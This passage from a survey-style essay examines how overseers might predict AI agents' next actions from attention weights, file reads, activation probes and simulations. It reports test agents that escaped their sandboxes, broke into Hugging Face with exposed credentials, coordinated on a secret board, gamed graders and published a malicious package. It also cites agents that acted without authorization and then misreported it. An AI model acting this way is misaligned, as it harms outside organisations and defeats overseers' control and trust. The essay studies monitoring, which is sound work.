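In their most interesting test, they imposed a trained network's attention weights on a much simpler network that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, the simple network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the imposed ones. The trained network's weights evidently contained information about which words were important, and this information was useful even to a network that hadn't produced them.

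Developers can also train a network to give much the same answers while its attention weights mislead anyone who reads them. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the simple network usually performed poorly when guided by misleading weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.70 with these weights and 0.86 with equal weights. This test might help detect misleading weights, though on one of the four datasets they worked as well as the ordinary ones.

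Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. An overseer wants a faithful account before the agent decides. Neither side tested whether attention can provide that, because their networks read a finished text and gave one answer.

### The dispute in newer models

Whether attention weights can explain a network's predictions is still an open question. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and shows the attention on each sentence as part of its explanation. The paper sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argue that attention can serve as an explanation, but it also tests whether the predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are deleted.

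Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, are more optimistic about attention in modern language models. They score each token by how consistently it receives the highest attention across layers. Their method was about as faithful as more complicated ones and used 22% less memory. Combining many layers apparently recovers some information that is missing from a single layer.

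Extra commas had helped the models that Dangal and Shakya tested, but in their main experiment extra attention to commas did not, which counts against attention as the explanation. Before softmax, they added a bonus to the scores of punctuation and of small words such as "the" and "of" in every head of every layer. They confirmed that the weights had moved; at short range, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The extra attention made no difference to the performance of GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and it may have harmed a larger LLaMA model. In a fourth model, gains and losses cancelled out.

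That result seriously weakens the case for reading average weights. It does less to weaken the case for checking whether one particular head is fixed on one file name, because the researchers nudged every head at once. The largest model had about three billion parameters, and they ran both LLaMA models from only two random starts.

There is less evidence for robots. The robot model that Zhu and colleagues started from usually succeeded with little of its attention on the relevant regions, so an observer who assumed the region with the most attention was the target would often have been wrong.

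### Making the weights more trustworthy

Designers can restrict the information an agent can use, as Mott and colleagues did. Jain and Wallace recommend a stricter version, hard attention, in which a network selects a few inputs and discards the rest, so its decisions can depend only on the inputs it selected.

In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tried a softer restriction on simulated robot arms. Their network can highlight only one oval region of the camera image at a time, defined by five numbers for its position, size and tilt. They taught the network where to put the oval by comparing similar views that had led to different rewards, reasoning that whatever differed between the views probably mattered. On one task, a robot without the oval needed about two and a half times as many practice steps to reach a 50% success rate as a robot with it.

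A single oval would be much easier for an observer to follow than a map with a dozen bright patches. Lee and colleagues present the oval as an explanation of the robot's actions. They measured how fast the robots learned and how often they succeeded, but didn't check whether the oval moves to an object before the arm does. They also point out that one region is too few for a robot working with two hands.

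Neither design completely blocks information from outside the attended area. The oval dims the rest of the image but doesn't remove it. In both designs, earlier layers mix neighbouring pixels before attention applies, and in Mott's agents those layers also carry information from earlier frames. A bright cell may therefore contain information about something that was next to it, or that was there a moment ago.

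Intervention tests can show which weights to trust. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each explanation as a falsifiable claim, such as "this object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it and will therefore act in a certain way." The researcher then changes the object and watches what the agent does. Researchers can also change attention weights directly, much as Li and colleagues moved their robot's predicted gaze. The 2019 dispute shows that the new weights should be ones the network might plausibly have produced. It is also worth checking that the weights moved, as Dangal and Shakya do, because otherwise a result of "no effect" could just mean that the intervention didn't work.

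An overseer could do most of this testing in advance, on a copy of the agent. If changing the attention weights in a few heads reliably changes which file a coding agent opens, those are the heads to watch when the real agent is working. The overseer would have to repeat the tests after any further training.

### Agents that predict their own attention

A more speculative idea is to train agents so that their attention becomes easier for others to understand. It comes from a neuroscience theory that people keep a simplified model of their own attention, called an attention schema, and use something similar to track what other people are attending to. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, built a version of this into small image-recognition networks.

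All the networks learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of them had an extra part that predicted the network's own attention, and this prediction counted for 5% of the training objective. The extra part also switched off some of the attention weights.

Farrell and colleagues then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. They trained another network, the receiver, to tell the real recordings from the scrambled copies. Guessing would be right half the time. They froze most of the receiver before this training, so it had to rely largely on what it had already learned from its own pictures.

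| Which network had an attention schema | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Sender only | 71% |
| Receiver only | 55% |
| Neither | 53% |

A schema in the sender made far more difference than one in the receiver. This is convenient for oversight, because a developer could add the schema to the agent that needs watching. Networks with a schema were no better at recognising pictures, or at switching to a new pair of pictures, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from a bigger network. Farrell and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler and more regular, and they think the same may have happened here.

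Another explanation is possible. Only the recordings from senders with a schema had some of their weights switched off, and those gaps may have made them easier to tell from scrambled ones, whether or not the sender could predict itself. Recognising scrambled attention also falls far short of predicting what a network will do next.

Their last experiment comes closer to that. Two networks coloured in the same picture, both choosing pixels at the same time each turn. Together they earned reward for each new pixel and lost reward when both chose the same pixel in the same turn. Each could see what its partner had already coloured but not what it was about to colour, so predicting the partner's choice could increase their reward. The average reward over all of training was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for pairs in which only one did, and 1.76 for pairs in which neither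 did.

In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more pixels as training went on, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the partner with the schema had become easier to predict. A partner that colours very little might also just be easy to avoid. The networks had no access to each other's attention in this game, so any improvement in prediction came from the partner's past actions.

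## What language-model agents read before they act

A language-model agent has to request most of the information it uses, and its log records these requests but not its attention weights.

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that can act on a computer. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model has read so far. The model reads this longer text and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit. *CORVUS* (2026) calls this the thought–action–result loop, because the model usually writes some reasoning before each request.

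Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date that appears in the wrong format. The agent might search the project for "format_date", open the file that contains it, open the matching tests, change one line, and run the tests. The first three steps are information requests. Each leaves a separate plain-text log entry with the file name or search terms, so an overseer doesn't have to judge whether a camera has settled or which of several hundred attention heads matters. The program running the agent can also hold back a request until somebody has checked it, since the model can't see the result until the program supplies it.

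Separating reading from writing takes some care. *TrajMark* (2026) sorts the actions of coding agents into five families, three of which only read: exploring folders, searching for text, and opening files. *RepoMirage* (2026) counts a file as accessed only if its contents reach the agent, so a name in a folder listing doesn't count. But many agents work by typing shell commands, which can both read and change files. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) checked a method that spots edits by searching each command for certain strings. In 473 of 10,240 runs, the method missed at least one command that appeared to have changed a file, such as a copy or a short script. An overseer who relied on it could think an agent was still only reading when it had already started to make changes.

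### How much reading leads to a change

Most coding agents open many more files than they edit, so an overseer can't simply read their plans from the log. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, analysed 14,922 runs by three Claude models and three Qwen models on 2,487 programming tasks. For each run, they divided the number of files the agent read or edited by the number it changed in its final submission.

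The agent touched about as many files as it changed in 34% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the largest Claude model tested, and in 9% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. In about 80% of the successful Qwen runs, the agent touched more than twice as many files as it changed, so predicting a change to every file it opened would have been wrong more often than right. These counts don't show whether the files an agent opens first are the most likely to change. The Claude and Qwen models also ran in different agent software, which could account for some of the gap between them.

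A file can matter to a plan even if the agent doesn't change it, so a more generous standard also counts files with content that the agent's result cites. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to prove programs correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents could use a specialised library called Aeneas. In successful runs, only 10% to 36% of the Aeneas files an agent accessed contained something its finished proof cited.

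*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) warns against counting a file as waste just because nobody marked it as necessary. A careful programmer reads some files to learn that they don't need changing.

Agents also reread files. In runs by Claude Sonnet 4, *CORVUS* found that 834 of 3,207 file reads, or 26%, were repeats. The agent had often lost track of the earlier copy in a long record, or the file had changed, or the agent wanted to check that its edit had worked. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports about 15 repeated reads per run, in runs of 75 to 85 actions. A repeated read may therefore be a sign of renewed interest in a file, or the agent may only be recovering or checking its contents.

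What an agent does right after reading depends heavily on the agent. *AutoSpec* used a statistical model to divide each run into phases by the dominant kind of action. After a reading phase, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote part of a proof next in 97% of cases and GPT-6 in 98%. The figure was only 43% for GLM 5.3 and 18% for Leanstral 1.5, because both more often queried a tool that answers questions about the code. An observer could be almost sure that Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 would write next, but not of what it would write.

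The link is weaker over single steps. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) followed how coding agents use technical documents. After reading one, an agent went on to read another 27% of the time and to edit one 11% of the time.

Opening the right file doesn't guarantee that the agent will see what to do, either. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and fix bugs that nobody had described to them. On 20 of their 100 software projects, they also gave the agent the names of all the files that needed fixing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, then fixed 11% of the bugs. When the researchers gave it the original bug reports, it fixed 75%. Knowing where to look evidently helped much less than knowing what was wrong, and an observer who expected a repair after seeing the agent open a faulty file would usually have been wrong.

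### Using a file without opening it

The agents in *AutoSpec* also used Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics. Opus 5.5 cited Mathlib constantly in its proofs but had accessed only 6.1% of the files it cited. The other agents had accessed between 20% and 44% of theirs. The agents presumably remembered the theorems from training. Aeneas is much less widely known, and Opus 5.5 had accessed 63% of the Aeneas files it cited.

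An observer who watches what an agent looks up sees what is unfamiliar to the agent but misses most of what it already knows. This matters for oversight because an agent is most likely to remember the well-known ways of causing harm. For example, it might have to look up the name of a particular company's server, but not how people commonly guess passwords.

Instructions can also replace looking. *AutoSpec* gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guide naming useful Aeneas results, and the agent solved 34 problems that it had failed before. In these runs it accessed 12 Aeneas files per problem, compared with 17 in the runs that had succeeded without the guide. It accessed only 67% of the files it cited, down from 100%, but 43% of the files it accessed were useful, up from 10.5%. The two sets of runs covered different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent with good instructions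 accesses fewer files and that each one reveals more about its plans.

### Judging an unfinished record

These studies concern ordinary programming, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the early steps of a task that an unethical act is coming. It contains 1,000 paired records from academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Each pair describes the same task done once honestly and once with a hidden unethical aim. The researchers cut each unethical record just before the first openly unethical step, so every step the monitor sees is defensible on its own.

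In one example, an organiser of doctoral admissions publishes the criteria, revises their weights, and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. These steps are normal, but in the unethical version they prepare for choosing candidates with ties to particular professors.

The researchers scored monitors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unethical) with recall (the share of unethical records that the monitor flags):

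F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor that labels every record unethical has a recall of 1. Half the records are unethical, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 1/1.5, or 0.667. Any useful monitor should have a higher F1. The table gives averages over the five domains.

| Monitor | All steps before the unethical one | First 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | no score given |
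| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | no score given |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 0.796 | 0.27 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 | 0.04 |
| Calling every record unethical | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 0.588 | 0.18 |
| Guard models, three sizes | 0.175–0.261 | 0.04–0.15 |

The guard models, which are language models trained specifically to detect unsafe text, did worst. They were trained on openly harmful material, so they presumably flagged little in these records. Two small general models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, scored far higher than the guard models, even though their averages, both 0.667, suggest that they labeled nearly everything unethical.

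That ranking shows that F1 on balanced pairs penalizes false alarms too lightly. The researchers therefore recalculated the results for a setting where only 8% of records are unethical. There, only 35% of the records Gemma3-27B flagged would be unethical. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical records but raised almost no false alarms, so many overseers would prefer it despite its lower F1. The 8% figure is a stand-in, taken from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious.

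Switching on reasoning, so that the model thinks in writing before it answers, lowered the average score of all four Qwen3 models tested. With reasoning on, Qwen3-30B missed 52% of the unethical records, up from 27%. In the written reasoning, models often approved a step because it followed an official procedure, or judged each step separately without assessing the steps together. But reasoning did bring the models' estimates of how likely a record was to end badly closer to people's estimates.

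Most scores fell sharply when the monitors saw less of the record. In a record with six steps before the unethical one, 40% is about two steps, and few monitors could make use of them. The probe scored near zero because it flagged hardly any unethical records. Some of the information may still have been there, since a probe's F1 depends on the alarm threshold its designers set. GPT-4o did much better with less evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. GPT-5-mini scored 0.85 with all the steps and 0.82 with the first 40%, but it had written the records, so its scores are poor evidence of how well an independent monitor would do.

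The human score of 0.907 comes from a sample of 40 records per domain, and the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3, so it covers only people who were reasonably good at the task. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Oddly, people scored lower, between 0.76 and 0.86, on complete records that included the unethical act, though the two sets of scores may not use the same measure.

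The records are also very different from a real agent's log. GPT-5-mini invented them, and the researchers then had a model rewrite phrases such as "presented as" that gave the hidden aim away. A real agent with a hidden aim might leave different traces. The steps include all kinds of preparation, such as changing rules and holding discussions, and only some involve looking anything up. *PreAct-Bench* is therefore evidence that preparation can sometimes reveal an aim shortly before the act, but it doesn't establish how much the information requests alone would reveal.

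### What agents had looked up before they broke out

The best real-world evidence comes from agents that left their test environments in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI and Britain's AI safety laboratory disclosed further escapes on the same day in August.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to make an internal server fetch outside material. The report doesn't record what,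 if anything, the agent had looked up first.

The account of 13 May gives the order of events. Another agent, which had permission to use the internet, needed a missing protein database file. It searched for the file by name and in several other ways. When it found nothing, it searched the Hugging Face website, reasoning that its exercise might have come from there. It then used another person's access token, which was already exposed online, to continue the search.

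The July sequence is less helpful because OpenAI describes how the agents got around the controls keeping them offline, but not what they had read beforehand. The searches it does describe came afterwards. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent searched for solutions to its test, found an application running a related test on another company's platform, and broke into it. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and on 11 July the break-in at Hugging Face began. The agents' interest in the answers to their tests was therefore visible before they attacked Hugging Face, but only after their first unauthorised act.

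Once online, some agents read the research paper and the public code behind their test. They concluded that finding the hidden answer would not be enough to score, because the grader would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model gained access to the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, far below the 8% in *PreAct-Bench*, and these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet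 access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In one of the three incidents, Claude clearly read before it acted. It found a setup document for a company's new developers that told them to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude then published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic's account of the other two incidents begins with Claude failing to reach its assigned target. Claude then searched more widely and found real companies' systems. Anthropic doesn't describe any particular document or search that pointed to either attack.

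### The same reading for different reasons

Someone watching these logs live would have had trouble knowing when to worry, because almost everything either agent read would have fit an honest run. The agent trying to get the protein file acted as a conscientious researcher would until it used the token. Reading setup instructions is also ordinary, since a new developer reads them first.

In the Anthropic cases, even the search for weaknesses was part of the models' assigned work. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and the harm happened because the targets were real. A model that recognised this could stop, and one did, though only after it had broken in. Two agents with the same goal, beliefs and reading could therefore differ in whether they did harm, depending on whether someone had disconnected a machine.

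An agent may also look around out of curiosity, before it has any plan. OpenAI describes an agent in training that was told to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface that had no way to set the time. The agent explored broadly, discovered that its browser had far more power over the computer than it should have had, and used that power to change the time. It probably had no plan to take control of the computer when it started exploring, so no observer could have read one from where it looked. The setup document may also have given Claude the idea in this way. These looks came before the act, but they were not anticipatory attention in the strict sense. They are still worth watching, as long as the overseer asks what the agent could now do with what it has found, and not only why it went looking.

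Developers can't simply train agents to stop exploring. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July attacks, agents more often searched for hidden files and evaluation code and inspected network and system settings. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. But OpenAI also notes that people often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate wanted exploration from unwanted.

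A request is informative only if harmful agents make it more often than honest ones, so it helps to know the task. A programmer fixing a test has good reason to read the test's code, but an agent being tested has much less reason to read the code that will grade it.

It also helps to know whether the agent is making progress. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the secret message board they used to coordinate. The two Anthropic incidents that began with an unreachable target fit the same pattern. But agents get stuck far too often for that alone to justify an alarm. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) finds that, for most coding models, opening more and more files eventually becomes a sign of struggle, and most struggling agents simply fail. When an agent is stuck and also starts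 asking for things outside its task, an overseer has more reason to look closely than either sign would give alone.

Some requests have few innocent explanations, whatever the task. On 10 July, after the agent found the Hugging Face credentials, it checked whether the accounts they belonged to could change material on the site. An agent that had found the credentials by accident would have had no need to know this. By then, though, looking was no longer harmless, because the agent had to use somebody else's credentials to check.

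## Reading the plan from internal activity instead

Where an agent looks is indirect evidence of its plan. If a network has already selected its next step, its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, should reflect that choice. An overseer with access to the network could try to read the decision from them. A large language model produces thousands of activations per layer for every token, with no labels to show what they represent.

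### How a probe works

To find a decision among the activations, researchers usually train a probe. They record the activations at a fixed point in many runs, such as just before each command, and note what the agent did next. Then they fit one weight to each activation so that the formula

P(action) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

gives high probabilities before the action and low ones at other times. The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The researchers then test the probe on runs that they kept out of its training.

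A good score shows that the activations contain information correlated with the action, but not that the agent uses that information. If an agent tends to edit files late in a run, a probe that detects conversation length will predict edits fairly well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also reports that an agent's activations reliably show whether it needs a tool, even when it fails to act accordingly. An overseer who read "needs a tool" as "will use a tool" would be wrong in those cases.

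This is why probes need an intervention test, like the one in which researchers moved a robot's predicted gaze point and watched its hand. The researcher adds a pattern to the activations that changes the probe's output, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Any large enough change to the activations might disrupt a network, so the researcher should also try random or unrelated patterns of about the same size.

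### Arrows on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the game well although nobody built a planner into it. The network, which has a design called DRC, learned by trial and error and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

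Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that any planning the network did would be square by square. They trained probes to predict, from these numbers, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could do little computation of its own. These probes did far better than similar probes that read the board instead of the network.

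When the researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes' predictions of its future behavior became more accurate. An observer could therefore have read most of a route before the agent took a step, but an early reading might have shown a draft that the network was about to discard.

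For the intervention test, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route to the boxes. Without intervention, it took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. The same method worked 56% to 81% of the time on routes for pushing a box. Random patterns of similar size worked 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

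This is much stronger evidence of a plan than the bands of attention along the corridors in Ms Pacman. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps partly because people's interpretations of them can be subjective, as Atrey and colleagues had argued.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that an overseer of such a network may not need a probe. They examined another DRC network one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, laid out over the whole board. Many channels each stood for a single direction, and a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would move that way when it reached the square. Some of these channels predicted moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes were going to pass through the same square in different directions, one channel could hold the second move until the first was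 done.

The researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the network's success rate dropped by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by about 11%. They also altered the channels for box and agent movement to change the agent's next move, which worked 88% of the time. Altering the patterns that earlier probes had found worked 83% of the time for box movements but only 21% for agent movements. So a probe can find information about a plan without finding the exact numbers that the network acts on.

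Sokoban is an unusually convenient case for an overseer because the network's layers have the same layout as the board and every plan consists of moves in four directions. Nobody knows in advance what the equivalent of a square would be for an agent that edits software.

### Running the agent ahead of itself

An overseer who has a copy of the agent can also run the copy in a simulation and see what it does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this with reading the agent's internal state, using four kinds of Sokoban player. MuZero and Thinker explicitly simulate possible futures before they move. DRC has no built-in planner but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

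For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The predictor for MuZero was right 40% of the time when it received the board and MuZero's current move, and 87% of the time when it also received the simulated future that MuZero had explored most. MuZero plans again at every step and doesn't have to follow that future, but it evidently did most of the time.

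Activations from DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether DRC's activations contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the board. Interventions by Bush and colleagues have since supported the idea that they contain a plan.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Here the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help. They think this is because the blue square had no effect on the reward, so the agents didn't need to keep track of it. That would be a serious limitation for an overseer, because an agent may have no internal record of a side effect that doesn't affect its own goal, even if the side effect matters a lot to people.

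The simulations needed a world model, a network that predicts how the game will change after each action. Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA inside such a model for five moves and gave the result, called a rollout, to the predictor. When the model was accurate, the predictor did even better with these rollouts than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. They then made accurate modelling difficult by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Predictions of moves generally lost less accuracy with internal plans than with rollouts. A bad simulation can show an agent situations it never met in training, and the agent may then behave differently than it would in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither method consistently lost less accuracy.

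The internal plans came from two agents and the rollouts from the other two, so some of the difference between the two methods could come from the agents.

An overseer can simulate a language model's next stretch of reasoning by letting the model continue writing. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) generated ten continuations after every sentence that four models wrote, to estimate how likely the model was to end up doing something, such as complying with a request it should refuse. One small model had a 70% chance of complying after it began with "Okay, so I need to", and a 40% chance after "Alright, so I need to".

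That many continuations would be too slow and expensive for monitoring a working agent. *SPORK* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation and was designed to make agents faster. Right after a model starts reasoning, the software forces it to write a tool call. On five sets of tasks, the tool in this forced call matched the one the model eventually chose 75% to 99.6% of the time, but the exact arguments, such as the search terms, matched only 8% to 84%. On one set, the argument match rose from 8% at the start of the reasoning to 61% when it was four-fifths done and 97.5% at its end. If an agent does everything through a command line, an overseer needs to know the command, because the tool's name doesn't show what the agent plans to do.

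### Before the command exists

*Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash* (Sarfati, 2026) tested whether a probe could tell from a coding agent's activations that it was about to change a file that existed before it arrived. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, published the study in September. The agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, worked at the command line on real bug reports from public software projects. In some runs it was told to fix the bug, and in others only to diagnose it and leave existing files alone. After each command, a program compared every file with its original, so no one had to judge what counted as an overwrite.

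Sarfati measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen overwrite above a randomly chosen harmless command. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a first experiment, the probe reached 0.981, but it was mostly detecting which tool the agent was about to use. The agent had a command line and a special editing tool, and it used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites. A detector given only the agent's next tool scored 0.959.

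So Sarfati removed the editing tool and collected another 7,914 commands, 546 of them overwrites. About nine in ten overwrites were now Python scripts, but only 13% of Python scripts were overwrites. Sarfati paired nearly every overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, from a similar point in a different run and with a similar length of text before it. To score well, the probe now had to distinguish scripts that would change an existing file from scripts that wouldn't, because detecting that a script was coming was no longer enough.

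The probe read the activations at the marker that opens a tool call, when the agent had committed to using a tool but hadn't written any of the command. On 350 paired commands from four projects absent from its training data, it scored 0.986. A probe trained only to recognise Python commands scored 0.655 on the same task, and a detector that used the step number, the length of the text and whether the agent had written any reasoning scored 0.576. The first experiment's probe, applied unchanged, still scored 0.940, so that probe had learned something about overwriting after all.

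The agent wrote no reasoning before more than half of these commands, so a monitor that depends on reasoning has nothing to read. The probe still scored 0.978 on those commands. On the 156 commands that followed some reasoning, Sarfati compared the probe with several ways of reading the text.

| Detector | What it read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 0.994 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Written reasoning | 0.893 |
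| Classifier based on word counts | Written reasoning | 0.893 |
| Keyword list with fitted weights | Written reasoning | 0.786 |
| Fixed keyword list | Written reasoning | 0.635 |

The probe caught 97% of the overwrites and the judge caught 9% when each was set to flag about 1% of harmless commands.

The judge, however, saw only a short description of the setting and the reasoning just before the command, whereas the agent's activations can draw on everything the agent has read and written so far. In one case, an editing script had failed because it ran in the wrong folder, and the agent's next reasoning ended "Rerun without that." The judge put the chance of an overwrite at 20 out of 100. Anyone who had seen the failed script would have known that the agent was about to try editing the file again. A judge with the whole log might close some of the gap.

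Most of the probe's mistakes were reasonable. Its few false alarms were mainly attempted edits that failed, and most of the overwrites it missed were indirect, such as running a script the agent had written several steps earlier. It also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created, which didn't count as overwrites. It seems to have learned to detect an intention to edit an existing file. These scores come from reading the activations, not changing them, so they don't show that the agent uses the pattern the probe found.

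The agent was also allowed to make every overwrite. In 4,974 tool calls under instructions to leave existing files alone, it never changed any of them. If the activations before a forbidden edit resemble those before a permitted one, the same probe would work, and the overseer would only have to add the rule. But an agent about to break an instruction may be in a different internal state, and this study can't show whether it is.

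Other researchers have started studying that case and seem to disagree. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that internal states do forecast unauthorized actions. It also describes why an overseer shouldn't rely on what the agent writes. Agents that have acted without authorization often ask for permission afterwards as if they hadn't yet acted and, if refused, report that they couldn't complete the action. However, *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites a paper titled "Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action", which has three negative results on spotting misaligned actions in advance.

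Work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, shows how easily a probe can pick up on the situation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares ordinary probes with a detector that has no access to the model and uses only seven numbers describing the position and length of the text. In familiar applications, the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 and the detector scored 0.96 to 0.98. When each attack was paired with a matching example without the planted text, and position no longer revealed the attack, the detector's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes fell to about 0.87, so they had learned something about the attack itself, though less than their first scores suggested.

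### When there is a decision to read

Sarfati's probe worked at the last moment before the command. A separate probe, trained on the token just before the marker and then applied further back, scored 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier (roughly the length of a short sentence).

Some of that decline may come from using a probe at a different point in the response from where it was trained. Kortukov and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on reasoning models. They trained one only on final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text, and the other on sentences throughout the response, each labelled with how likely the behaviour still was. The probes trained on final answers were considerably worse at predicting future behaviour, especially early in the reasoning. Those trained on the whole response predicted which behaviour was more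 likely with 64% to 91% accuracy. A network may represent behaviour it is going to produce differently from behaviour it is already producing, so a probe meant for early warning should be trained on early examples.

That won't help if the network hasn't decided yet. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes at several points in the reasoning of a model that could either act or hold back. Until three-quarters of the way through, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a classifier that read only the text. At the end, they scored 0.976. Even that score calls for caution, because activations at the end can contain information copied from the reasoning the model has just written.

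Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found almost the opposite. They asked two small models questions, only some of which called for a tool. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a tool, with scores above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The scores dipped as the reasoning began and recovered by its end.

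These researchers did run an intervention test. They added the average difference between "tool" and "no tool" activations, and at the highest strength the models reversed their decision in 11% to 79% of cases when reasoning was on. Adding an unrelated pattern of similar strength never reversed a decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the intervention, it reasoned in favor of setting the volume to 100 and did so. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen no sign that the intervention had caused the action.

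The two results may be compatible. Whether a question needs one of the available tools is often obvious from the question, so the model can decide immediately. Kortukov and colleagues found that between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, led to different outcomes in repeated runs. On the other prompts, the model had in effect decided before it started to reason, so an overseer might be able to detect the decision at that point with a probe. If the model makes the choice later, the overseer can't detect it that early.

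### Reading the log through another network

The detector in *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) passes the complete log of an agent's run through a separate language model and probes that model's activations. It therefore doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

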